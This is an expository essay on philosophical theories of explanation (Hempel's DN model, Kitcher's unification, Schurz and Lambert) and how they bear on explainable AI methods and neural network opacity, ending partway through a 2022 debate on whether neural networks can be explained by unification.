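# Kitcher's unification and van Fraassen's why-questions as standards for explainable AI

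## What explainable AI tries to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. For example, a loan applicant may want to know why a bank's model rejected the application, or a doctor may want to know why a hospital's model flagged a scan. People wanted such explanations before today's models existed. MYCIN, an early rule-based program for choosing antimicrobial drugs, had a question-answering component that let physicians follow the reasoning behind its advice (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, 2024). Because people had written MYCIN's rules, showing which ones it had applied was a fair answer. A modern neural network has no hand-written rules to show, and XAI researchers have not agreed on what should take their place, or even on what "explanation"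 means.

Philosophers of science have argued about what counts as an explanation for much longer than XAI researchers have, and two of their theories yield tests for an XAI method. Philip Kitcher holds that to explain is to derive many phenomena using the same few patterns of argument. Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines what the question means.

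### Opaque with every weight in view

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the initial weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. The result is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can look up any weight and, given enough time, recompute any output.

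Researchers still call such a network opaque. One reason is that nobody can keep millions of parameters in mind while following a calculation through them. Another, which Schuster and Boge (2025) stress in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, is that the parameters have no content of their own. A number in a physicist's model usually stands for something, such as a mass or a rate of decay, whereas a weight is an adjustable number that comes out of training unlabelled. The network's builders cannot say what it stands for either, because they "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks.

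Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained function encodes, while learning opacity is a failure to understand how the weights evolved. Designers have full access to the learning process and may still not understand it, so learning opacity, at least, cannot be due to restricted access.

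The philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of essential opacity, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), fits these cases. A process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person, given their nature, cannot know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a knower, and it is not confined to neural networks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a weighted sum becomes incomprehensible when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even though a user can inspect each weight.

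Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the full model together with its training data might count as a complete explanation of an output, but no human could comprehend it. Any explanation that a person can use therefore leaves out most of the model. The question is which parts it can omit and still explain the output.

### The main kinds of method

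**Feature attribution** estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's output. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME returns "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

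In an invented example, a credit model's average score is 60, and one applicant scores 20. Given only her income, the expected score is 50; given only her debts, it is 45. If income is considered first, it accounts for 10 points of the gap between her score and the average, and debts account for the other 30. If debts are considered first, they account for 15 and income for 25. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 17.5 points for income and 22.5 for debts, which add up to the full gap of 40. Neither figure has to appear in the model's own computation. Barez and colleagues observe that attribution methods identify which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. Different methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

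**Surrogate models** are simpler models that imitate a complex one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes training a decision tree, a rule list or a short weighted sum to reproduce the outputs of the complex "teacher" model. The idea goes back at least to TREPAN, a 1995 program that extracted decision trees from neural networks. LIME's weighted sum is also a surrogate, but it only has to match the complex model near a single input.

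**Counterfactual explanations** identify changes to the input that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the standard example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Such an explanation can be given without describing the model's internal logic. Many are usually true at once, since a smaller loan or a longer employment record might also have changed the result, and the "closest" change is not always the most helpful to know.

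**Example-based methods** explain a prediction by presenting examples from the data. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how a prediction would change if developers retrained the model without a given training example. *Under the Influence*, a controlled evaluation from 2026, tested whether the highest-scoring examples have the property at issue. The examples were relevant on average, but some lacked that property, since a training example can score highly by sharing some other feature with the query.

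**Mechanistic interpretability** explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and what they compute. Its practitioners look for units of representation and the "circuits" that connect them. They then intervene, for example by switching a component off to see whether the output changes, and this intervention supports a causal claim. The usual weakness is that an experimenter may find one real pathway to an output and miss others that contribute to it.

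### One output, a whole model, the world

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and what explains it the *explanans*. XAI methods differ in both, and much confusion comes from comparing methods that explain different things.

A local explanation explains one output, while a global explanation explains the behaviour of the model as a whole. One cannot infer the global explanation directly from a local one, because a feature that decides one case may hardly matter in most others, and a feature that matters in most cases may hardly matter in this one. For example, the counterfactual about the £45,000 income does not show how the model treats applicants with other debts and other jobs.

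A model can also be used to explain the world. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes five parts of machine learning: a system in the world, a dataset sampled from it, the function learned from the data, the model that computes the function, and the procedure that trained the model. Understanding *of* a model takes one of the last three as its explanandum, while understanding *with* a model uses the model as part of the explanans for the data or the world. Räz also corrects the common remark that loan applicants have no interest in a model's inner workings, since they may not want the workings explained to them but still need an explanation of their refusal that draws on those workings.

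Explaining a model's prediction does not always explain the subject matter, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation was very useful for understanding the model, since it showed that nobody should trust the classifier, but it did not explain how atheist writing differs from Christian writing.

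*Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network closely, scoring 0.9186 on the paper's measure of agreement, but predicted the actual costs less accurately. High agreement with a model is evidence about that model, but whether it is also evidence about medical costs depends on how the model relates to them. In scientific work, that relation is often unclear. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) counts it as a form of opacity when researchers do not know how a model's components correspond to the real-world features it tracks.

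### The deductive-nomological model and its two troubles

A field guide can describe a bird species correctly in every line and explain nothing about it. Theories of explanation try to say what such a description lacks, and the modern debate begins with an answer that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, the deductive-nomological or DN model ("nomological" means, roughly, "lawful"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out its conditions. An explanation is a deductive argument of the form

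$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\; L_1,\dots,L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

in which the explanandum $E$ follows logically from particular circumstances $C$ and laws of nature $L$. All the premises must be true, and at least one law must be essential, so that the argument fails without it. Hempel's thought was that a person who had the premises could have expected the event, and in that sense understands why it happened.

Two counterexamples did lasting damage to the view that explaining a fact means deducing it from laws and other facts. One involves a flagpole 10 metres high, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. From these facts and the law that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, the angle and the same law, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the height.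 This is the problem of asymmetry, in which two facts can each be deduced from the other but only one explains the other.

The other counterexample illustrates the problem of irrelevance. A witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. One can then argue that all hexed salt dissolves in water, that this sample is hexed salt, and that it therefore dissolves in water. The argument is sound, but the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves.

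Both problems have close counterparts in XAI. Suppose a credit model refuses every applicant whose income is under £20,000. Then it also refuses every such applicant who applies on a Tuesday, and one can deduce a particular refusal from that rule even though the day makes no difference. If low income is the model's only ground for refusal, one can also deduce from a refusal that the applicant's income is under £20,000, but this does not explain why the applicant earns so little.

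A further difficulty applies only to computed outputs. A network's weights and input together entail its output, whereas most explanations in natural science do not entail what they explain. Schuster and Boge discuss a proposal to accept this derivation as a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, with the network's configuration in place of the law, but they doubt that a network is the kind of thing that instantiates a law. Even if they are wrong, anyone with the weights could already derive the output and still found the network opaque, so deducibility cannot be the only test of an explanation.

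Many philosophers conclude that Hempel's account of explanation left out causes, since a flagpole causes its shadow but a hex on salt does not cause it to dissolve. Kitcher instead keeps Hempel's derivations and adds a condition on which ones count as explanations. Van Fraassen denies that an explanation is an argument and makes relevance depend on the question being asked.

### Explanation and understanding

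Hempel linked explanation to understanding, but he distrusted the feeling of having understood. Bad explanations, such as conspiracy theories, can resolve someone's perplexity, while good ones may fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes later responses to this worry. Michael Friedman answered that understanding can have a psychological side without being merely subjective, just as knowledge does, since knowing something involves believing it. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Psychologists have given him some support. Frank Keil found that people commonly think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong.

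Apart from the feeling, "understanding" can refer to an objective feature of a body of knowledge or to an ability that a person has. In the first sense, the statements in a body of knowledge support and follow from one another whether or not a given reader notices. Jaegwon Kim read Hempel roughly this way, as holding that explanation rearranges the propositions we already accept to show their logical connections. In the second sense, car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Catherine Elgin and de Regt think this ability to handle new cases sets understanding apart. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa agree that understanding involves abilities but don't think these set it apart, because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too.

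In XAI the two senses can differ sharply. A surrogate tree with ten thousand branches that agreed with a credit model on every input would organise what is known about the model, but a loan officer could do almost nothing with it. Three lines of LIME output might let the same officer predict the model's response to similar applicants, but mislead her about everyone else. Definitions in the field tend not to distinguish the two senses. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that "provide qualitative understanding" of how the parts of an input relate to the output, so explanations bring understanding by definition.

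Researchers also cannot judge an explanation by checking it against the right answer, because, as Schuster and Boge point out, there is typically no known right answer. This leaves two questions. The first, a philosophical one, is what the output of an XAI method must do to count as an explanation, including whether it has to be true of the model. The second, which is partly experimental, is whether an output that meets that standard helps the person who receives it understand the model better.

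## Kitcher's account of explanation as unification

Kitcher agrees with Hempel that to explain a phenomenon is to derive a description of it, but he denies that we can tell whether a derivation explains by examining it alone. Deriving a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow is as valid as deriving the shadow's length from the height, and uses the same law, but only the second derivation explains its conclusion. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), which develops a theory he first set out in 1981, Kitcher proposes that a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies our beliefs.

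### From counting facts to counting patterns

The modern version of this idea comes from Michael Friedman, whose main example in 1974 was the kinetic theory of gases. Physicists once had to accept as separate facts that gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law relating pressure, volume and temperature, that they obey Graham's law about how fast they diffuse, and that they have the heat capacities they have. All three follow if gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth follow from the same laws. So we accept one fact without explanation, called a brute fact, instead of several. Friedman took this reduction to be the essence of scientific explanation.

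But facts are hard to count. "Gases obey the Boyle-Charles law and falling bodies obey Galileo's law" is a single sentence, but joining the two laws with "and" explains neither. Friedman therefore counted only independently acceptable sentences. Roughly, two sentences are independently acceptable if someone could have sufficient grounds for accepting one without having sufficient grounds for accepting the other. On his definition, a law that splits into independently acceptable parts cannot explain anything. Kitcher replied in 1976 that some explanations need two independently acceptable laws. The Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat, and physicists can accept either law without the other.

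In *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober show that a small change to Friedman's definition meets Kitcher's objection, but they find another fault. Suppose one physicist has separate evidence for each of two laws, while a colleague believes them only because they follow from a deeper law. By Friedman's definition, the deeper law explains the two laws for the first physicist but not for the colleague. Yet the laws and their logical relations are the same in both cases, and what explains what should not depend on who has which evidence.

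Kitcher's remedy was to count ways of arguing instead. In his view, understanding also involves seeing common patterns in situations that at first looked different. An astronomer who works out the orbit of Mars and then that of Venus starts from different masses and positions but argues in the same way both times. Kitcher counts that way of arguing once, however many planets she treats, and he measures unification by how many conclusions we can derive and how few ways of arguing we need to derive them.

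### Argument patterns and Mendel's peas

To count ways of arguing, Kitcher needs to say when two arguments use the same one. He begins with the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia." (An allele is a version of a gene, and a homozygous organism has two copies of the same version.) Replacing some of the non-logical words with letters gives a *schematic sentence*, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". *Filling instructions* specify what may replace the letters, here the name of an allele for A and of a trait for P. A series of schematic sentences is a *schematic argument*, and its *classification* records which sentences are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules of inference. An *argument pattern* consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

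A derivation fits a pattern if it has the same number of steps, the filling instructions turn each schematic sentence into the corresponding step, and each step has the role the classification gives it. Kitcher illustrates this with the pattern Mendel's followers used around 1900 to explain how traits pass from parents to offspring. The table shows this pattern and two ways of filling it in for a cross between two hybrids (Aa × Aa).

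| Step | Pattern | Pea seeds | Sickle-cell anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Premise | There are two alleles, A (dominant) and a (recessive) | R and r | N and s |
| 2. Premise | AA and Aa individuals have trait P; aa individuals have trait P′ | RR and Rr plants have round seeds; rr plants have wrinkled ones | NN and Ns people do not have the anaemia; ss people do |
| 3. Premise | The individuals have genotypes G₁, G₂ and so on | Both parents are Rr | Both parents are Ns |
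| 4. Premise | A parent with alleles y and z passes y to any one offspring with probability ½ | The same | The same |
| 5. From 3 and 4 | The expected distribution of genotypes in the offspring is D | ¼ RR, ½ Rr, ¼ rr | ¼ NN, ½ Ns, ¼ ss |
| 6. From 2 and 5 | The expected distribution of traits in the offspring is E | ¾ round, ¼ wrinkled | ¾ without the anaemia, ¼ with it |

Step 5 calculates the probability of each genotype. An offspring is RR only if both parents pass on R, which has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and the same reasoning gives ¼ for rr. It is Rr if the first parent passes on R and the second r, or the other way round, which has probability ¼ + ¼ = ½. Since RR and Rr plants both have round seeds, step 6 gives a 3:1 ratio of round to wrinkled. If one parent is rr, only step 3 changes, and the same pattern gives a ratio of 1:1. The conclusion concerns the expected distribution, so a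 pod with five round seeds and three wrinkled ones does not contradict it.

A biologist who has learned the pattern can explain both peas and blood disorders, which seem at first to have little in common. Kitcher thinks that learning a theory is largely a matter of learning its patterns. This would account for why some students can recite Newton's laws but cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter.

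The pattern is also limited to traits that depend on a single gene with two alleles, one of them completely dominant. Later geneticists first extended it to several genes with any number of alleles. Thomas Hunt Morgan's school then added the tendency of genes on the same chromosome to be inherited together, and molecular biologists showed in outline how to derive step 2, previously just assumed, from DNA sequences and the chemistry of the cell. Kitcher admits that too little was known about cells and embryos to complete that derivation for any trait, though work on sickle-cell anaemia came closer than most. Each of Mendel's general laws also turned out to have exceptions. A follower of Hempel, who thinks explanations need laws, would therefore struggle to say what classical genetics used to explain inheritance, whereas Kitcher can answer that the theory's generality lay in its patterns.

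Some patterns are not worth having, because they are so loose that any argument fits them or so strict that only one does. Kitcher calls how hard a pattern is to fit its *stringency*. Of two patterns with the same structure, the more stringent one allows fewer substitutions for its letters or keeps more of its vocabulary fixed. A pattern can also be more stringent than another because it spells out intermediate steps that the other leaves open. Mendel's pattern is fairly stringent, because anyone who uses it must talk about alleles, dominance and chances of one half.

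### The explanatory store

Kitcher defines the set of derivations that count as explanations. Let $K$ be the set of statements that a scientific community accepts at some time. Kitcher assumes that $K$ is consistent and contains everything that follows from its members. A derivation is acceptable relative to $K$ if all its premises belong to $K$ and every step is valid. Any set of arguments that derives some members of $K$ from others is a *systematization* of $K$. $K$ has a great many systematizations, including poor ones.

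A *generating set* for a systematization $D$ is a set of patterns $G$ such that every derivation in $D$ fits at least one of them. Kitcher also requires $G$ to be *complete*, meaning that $D$ must contain every acceptable derivation that fits a pattern in $G$. This rule stops people from using patterns selectively. Someone who accepts an argument as explaining the path of Mars must also accept an argument about Venus that fits the same pattern, provided its premises belong to $K$.

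Write $C(D)$ for the set of conclusions that the derivations in $D$ reach. The unifying power of a complete generating set $G$ then depends on three things:

- it rises with the number of conclusions in $C(D)$
- it rises with the stringency of the patterns in $G$
- it falls with the number of patterns in $G$

Kitcher calls the complete generating set with the most unifying power for an acceptable systematization its basis. The *explanatory store*, $E(K)$, is the systematization whose basis has the most unifying power. A derivation is an acceptable explanation for people who believe $K$ if it belongs to $E(K)$.

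"Acceptable" is weaker than "correct" because the premises must belong to $K$, which is only what the community believes, and a community with false beliefs can have a well-unified store. Kitcher treats correct explanation separately, in a way that depends on his view of causes.

Kitcher also does not insist on using logical derivation. In a note, he grants that it may be a "ham-fisted" way to develop the idea, and mentions that the philosopher Paul Churchland had urged him to see the advantages of connectionist approaches, which model thinking with neural networks.

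### Hexed salt and the flagpole

If Kitcher's theory works, it should exclude the counterexamples to Hempel's account, such as the derivation that explains why salt dissolves by citing its hex. Chemists have a pattern that derives whether a substance dissolves from its molecular structure, and it covers hexed and unhexed salt alike. If a store includes the derivation from the hex as well as the chemists' pattern, it has one more pattern than it needs, and if it drops the chemists' pattern, it can no longer explain why unhexed salt dissolves. Either way, it unifies less than the store we have. The same reasoning excludes the rule that a credit model refuses low earners who apply on a Tuesday, since a rule about income already covers every day of the week.

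In the flagpole case, our present store contains what Kitcher calls *origin-and-development* explanations, which derive an object's size from how it came into being and what has happened to it since. For a flagpole the derivation is short. Its maker intended it to be 10 metres high and carried out the plan, and nothing has altered it since. The derivation for a mountain range or an embryo is much longer but follows the same general pattern. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding new conclusions, because origin-and-development explanations already cover the sizes of flagpoles. If the shadow pattern replaced the origin-and-development pattern, we would lose conclusions about the sizes of objects in the dark, which cast no shadows.

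An opponent can try to widen the shadow pattern by finding some disposition connected with shadows for every object. An unlit tower would cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lit it, a pane of glass would cast one if someone painted it, and an embryo's gut would cast one if someone unrolled it and held it up to a lamp. Kitcher replies that these dispositions have nothing in common except that the opponent needs them, and he excludes patterns that rely on such arbitrary groupings. The predicates in a pattern must be *projectable*, which means that finding them true of some cases gives us reason to expect them to be true of others. For example, "dissolves in water" is projectable, but "is either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride" is not.

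The theory needs this ban because without it, anyone could disguise two patterns as one by joining them with "or", and counting patterns would be meaningless. Kitcher accepts that the ban also makes the result depend on the language in which a community states its beliefs, since that language determines which predicates are natural and which are patchwork. He allows a community to change its language to gain unity, as Maxwell did when he brought light and electromagnetic radiation under one kind of wave, but the community must be able to answer the existing arguments against the change.

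### Causes as a product of explanation

Kitcher holds that we regard shadows as depending causally on poles because our best-unified derivations run from poles to shadows. Most people would instead say that the height of the pole explains the shadow because the pole causes the shadow. On Kitcher's account, scientists develop patterns of derivation over generations, the community comes to see the facts in the conclusions as depending on the facts in the premises, and children pick up the resulting causal beliefs as they learn to talk.

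One of Kitcher's reasons goes back to David Hume, who pointed out that we observe one event following another but never observe the causing itself. Philosophers who explain explanation in terms of causes must therefore say how we know about causes. Kitcher uses a case with two billiard balls to show that controlled experiments are not enough. The balls roll across a transparent table under a lamp and collide, and their shadows on the floor meet at the same moment. The collision changes the second ball's direction, but the meeting of the shadows does not change the direction of the second ball's shadow. If we run trials in which the balls miss each other, the shadows miss each other too, and neither the second ball nor its shadow swerves. These trials seem to support the false claim about the shadows as much as the true claim about the balls. A better experiment lets the balls collide but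 removes one shadow by lighting part of the floor from below, and the other shadow still swerves. But to know that this experiment is better, we must already know a good deal about what causes what. Kitcher argues that unification can tell the two claims apart without such knowledge. We can derive the movement of any shadow from the movement of the object that casts it, even when there is only one shadow on the floor, while a pattern that derives the movements of shadows from other shadows covers far fewer cases.

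He also points to explanations in which causes play little or no part. Suppose that over a century the hospitals of a city record about 1.04 boys born for every girl. The explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before reaching it. A full causal history of the births would describe millions of eggs and sperm but leave this out. Mathematics involves no causes at all, yet mathematicians still distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that only convince. By the eighteenth century they could solve general equations up to the fourth degree, using separate tricks for the different kinds. Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought the tricks did not show *why* these equations have such solutions, and Évariste Galois later supplied a general theory that covered all of them. Kitcher can describe this as the replacement of several patterns by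 one, while a purely causal theory of explanation cannot account for it.

David Lewis objected that the world might not be unified. If real causes have little in common, the most unified set of derivations may leave some of them out. Kitcher replies that there are no causal facts independent of our search for order. He says a *correct* explanation is one that would remain in the explanatory store in the limit of inquiry, if science went on developing rationally forever. The world may still be messy, in that even the final store needs a great many patterns, but it cannot contain a cause that never appears in that store. This view is consistent, but it is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of explanation, and anyone who thinks that even ideal science might miss a cause will want to reject this part of his account.

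### Where the account runs into trouble

A more direct test of Kitcher's claim that causal order derives from unification is whether unification gets that order right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a counterexample that Eric Barnes published in 1992. Newton's mechanics works equally well in both directions of time. Given the planets' masses, an astronomer can use their present positions and velocities to derive where they will be in a century, or use their positions and velocities in a century to derive where they are now. In the simplest case, a probe that drifts away from a marker at 3 km per second and is now 2 km from it will be 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 km away in four seconds. From that later distance, she can derive the present one, 14 − 3 × 4 = 2 km. The backward derivations use the same laws, need the same sorts of premises and reach as many conclusions. But hardly anyone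 thinks that where a planet will be next century explains where it is today.

The shadow pattern lost because it covered fewer cases than its rival, but the backward derivations do not have that weakness. Kitcher cannot reply that both kinds of derivation explain because fundamental physics does not distinguish the two directions. He set out to recover our ordinary causal judgements, which do distinguish them. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, likewise concludes that Kitcher's theory cannot produce the direction of causal explanation in time, and therefore that unification is not sufficient for explanation.

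Gijsbers also presses a problem that Kitcher himself noticed in 1981. Every statement follows from itself, so the single pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement, yields every conclusion in $K$. Kitcher can dismiss this pattern because it has no stringency at all, but we can build stricter versions. For each pattern in the store, we can write a new one that accepts only the original's conclusions and derives each of them from itself. Gijsbers argues that the new patterns are equally few, yield the same conclusions and are at least as stringent. If so, Kitcher's criteria give us no reason to prefer the original store to one in which every fact is explained by itself.

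In 1981 Kitcher tried to exclude such patterns by counting a unification as spurious if loosening the pattern's filling instructions would let it yield any sentence at all. Gijsbers replies that this test excludes ordinary logical inference, which sometimes explains, as in "this rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses". The test also admits "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because that pattern yields only sentences about being bigger than the moon, however its filling instructions are loosened. The later ban on patchwork predicates does not obviously help. "The height of x is h, therefore the height of x is h" contains only ordinary words, and it covers every flagpole, mountain and embryo that the origin-and-development pattern covers.

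Kitcher might say that this pattern is less stringent than the origin-and-development pattern, which demands a whole history of the object. But his conditions for comparing stringency apply only to patterns with similar structures, which these two lack. Ranking whole stores raises a similar problem. Two stores might yield the same conclusions, one with three loose patterns and the other with five strict ones. Kitcher acknowledges that he gives no rule for deciding how much added stringency justifies an extra pattern. His conditions rank one store above another only if it is at least as good on all three factors and better on at least one. He hopes that whenever two stores have different virtues, someone can find a third that combines them, but he admits that he does not know whether this is true. He allows that for some sets of beliefs there may be no definite answer about which store is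 best.

The gap matters when we rank explanations that each have some merit, such as a short, rough account of a complicated system and a long, exact one. It does no harm in the cases of hexed salt and ordinary shadows, because there the rival explanatory store is clearly worse.

Some good explanations also do not seem to unify anything. Roche and Sober give the example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red. The explanation has two unrelated parts, pigment in the petals and paint on the hydrant, and a single story covering both would be wrong. They add, following the philosopher James Woodward, that Kitcher's theory is "winner-takes-all", because a derivation explains nothing if it belongs to a store even slightly less unified than the best one. Taken strictly, this would mean that Galileo's law of falling bodies explained nothing once Newton's mechanics had accounted for the same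 phenomena and more.

### Schurz's costs and gains

Gerhard Schurz, who developed a rival theory of unification with Karel Lambert in the 1990s, accepts much of this criticism of Kitcher. In *Unification and Explanation*, Schurz (2014) returns to a pattern that Kitcher had rejected in 1981 as too loose: "Whatever God wants, happens; God wants P; therefore P." Schurz points out that adding irrelevant detail, such as that God must have white hair, makes the pattern stricter but no more explanatory. He also doubts that looseness is a fault in itself. If physicists found a complete theory, one very general pattern might cover every physical fact, and nobody would consider that generality a flaw.

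Schurz and Lambert return to Friedman's idea of reducing the number of unexplained beliefs, but they weight beliefs differently. They first use a logical procedure to split a body of beliefs into its smallest units, so that joining two laws with "and" doesn't count as reducing the number of beliefs. They then divide the units into basic ones, which are taken as given, and unified ones, which follow from the basic ones. Adding a hypothesis to the basic beliefs reduces unification, and a more complex hypothesis reduces it more. Adding an observation to them has no effect. Deriving an observation increases unification, but by less if the derivation is only probable or does not cite causes.

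Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding a law lowers our score by 5 and each observation it explains raises the score by 1. A law that explains one observation then scores −4, while a law that explains eight scores 3. To explain the same eight observations by God's wishes, we need the general law about God and eight separate guesses about what God wanted. If each guess lowers the score by 2, the total is 8 − 5 − 16 = −13, and every further fact lowers it more. Deriving a fact from itself doesn't raise the score, because the fact is still a basic belief. Gijsbers agrees that this approach solves the problem of spurious unification.

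Schurz and Lambert's account does not supply a complete ranking, since it leaves the exact weights open and many comparisons undecided. It also includes causal principles from the start, whereas Kitcher wanted to derive them from the unity of our beliefs about flagpoles and shadows. Schurz maintains that unification can still justify a general theory of causation, but this is a more modest claim than Kitcher's.

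Schurz and Gijsbers disagree about explanations that do not unify. Schurz asks why Peter is flying past a third-floor window. The answer "Because a second ago he was flying past the fifth floor" gives a cause and allows a prediction, but is just as puzzling as what it was meant to explain. "Because the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet" removes the puzzle, since fire brigades do such things. Schurz concludes that an explanation satisfies us only if it makes our beliefs as a whole more unified. Gijsbers argues that one surprising event can explain another, and that unity matters only because it gives us a reason to believe the explanans.

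Weber and Van Dyck (2002) argue similarly in *Unification and explanation*. In their example, as Schurz reports it, truckers speed more often than car drivers because more of them have radar detectors. This answer may not unify much, since it leaves open why more truckers have detectors, but it identifies something one could change to reduce speeding. Schurz prefers a further explanation, that truckers' pay depends much more on the miles they drive, though he grants that the answer about detectors has some explanatory value.

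Schurz denies making the claim that Weber and Van Dyck attribute to him, that all explanation is unification. He treats "explanation" as a concept like "bird". Typical birds have wings and fly, but a penguin is still a bird. Typical explanations make an event expectable, cite its causes and unify our beliefs, but each of these can occur without the others. Weber and Van Dyck are pluralists too, and hold that unifying and causal explanations are different kinds, neither more fundamental than the other. If either view is right, a low score for unification counts against an explanation but doesn't disqualify it, and something can score high without explaining anything.

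## The dispute over whether neural networks can be explained by unification

In 2022 three philosophers disagreed in print about whether neural networks are unexplainable by Kitcher's standard. The dispute grew out of *What is Interpretability?*, in which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) rejected the common view that a model becomes less explainable as it becomes more complex. They tested that view against four philosophical models of explanation but left out Kitcher's.

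### Complexity and the four models

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being an explanation, a claim they call the indefeasibility thesis. The explanation may become worse or impossible to follow, but they treat those as separate matters.

They go through the models in turn. In the deductive-nomological (DN) model, we can explain why a steel bearing moves across a table by citing the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. If we replace that law with several more detailed laws that together entail it, the argument gets longer but its conclusion still follows. Hempel's inductive-statistical model explains an event by showing that a statistical law made it probable, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer. Further facts about the patient may change the probability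 but not the kind of inference. The other two models are causal. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model cites the processes and interactions that led to an event, while the new mechanist model describes the parts and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, such as the steps by which a cell makes proteins. A mechanism with more parts is harder to describe but still a mechanism.

Their treatment of hexed salt shows that the thesis is permissive. Adding a remark about the hex to a good DN explanation of why salt dissolves makes it much worse, but they still count it as an explanation. It stops being one only if a false premise, such as "all and only hexed salt dissolves", replaces a true one.

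Their main example is a classifier that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess the density of breast tissue, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. It is a ResNet-18, a network with 17 convolutional layers, which pass small grids of weights across an image, and a final layer that scores each class. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. It agreed with experts on 77% of the test images with four density categories and 87% with two, dense and non-dense. When a clinic used it, agreement rose to 90% and 94%, respectively.

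Erasmus and colleagues would give a DN explanation of one classification by deducing it from every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the output is the most probable class. They also include the output value among the premises, which would make the argument circular, but the deduction works without it.

They accept that nobody could take in such a list. In their view, understanding something requires an explanation of it, but people can have an explanation without understanding it. Complexity therefore threatens understanding rather than explanation, and interpretability methods help by turning an explanation people cannot follow into one they can.

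### Prasetya's objection and the reply

Prasetya (2022) accepts what the paper says about the four models, but argues in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network) that complexity does matter in Kitcher's theory. Prasetya's reason is that a set of argument patterns unifies more if it covers more phenomena and less if it needs more kinds of premise to do so.

Prasetya treats each run of the breast-density classifier as an argument in which pixel values fill the blanks. The argument is stringent because only pixel values may fill the blanks. But it covers a narrow range of phenomena, since the network only classifies images of breast tissue. It also needs a huge number of premises, since every weight and connection counts as one. Someone could join these premises with "and" to make a single premise, but Prasetya dismisses this as gerrymandering. The classifier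 therefore gives no unifying explanations, unless the weights follow from "a smaller set of principles". Prasetya thinks the same is true of AI systems in general.

On this view, some kinds of complexity do not count against an explanation. The Schrödinger equation takes more mathematics to understand than Newton's law of gravitation, but this difficulty is a fact about the people who study it. Unification concerns how efficiently a theory organises our beliefs, which Prasetya regards as an objective kind of understanding. If so, Erasmus and his co-authors cannot treat the whole problem of complexity as psychological.

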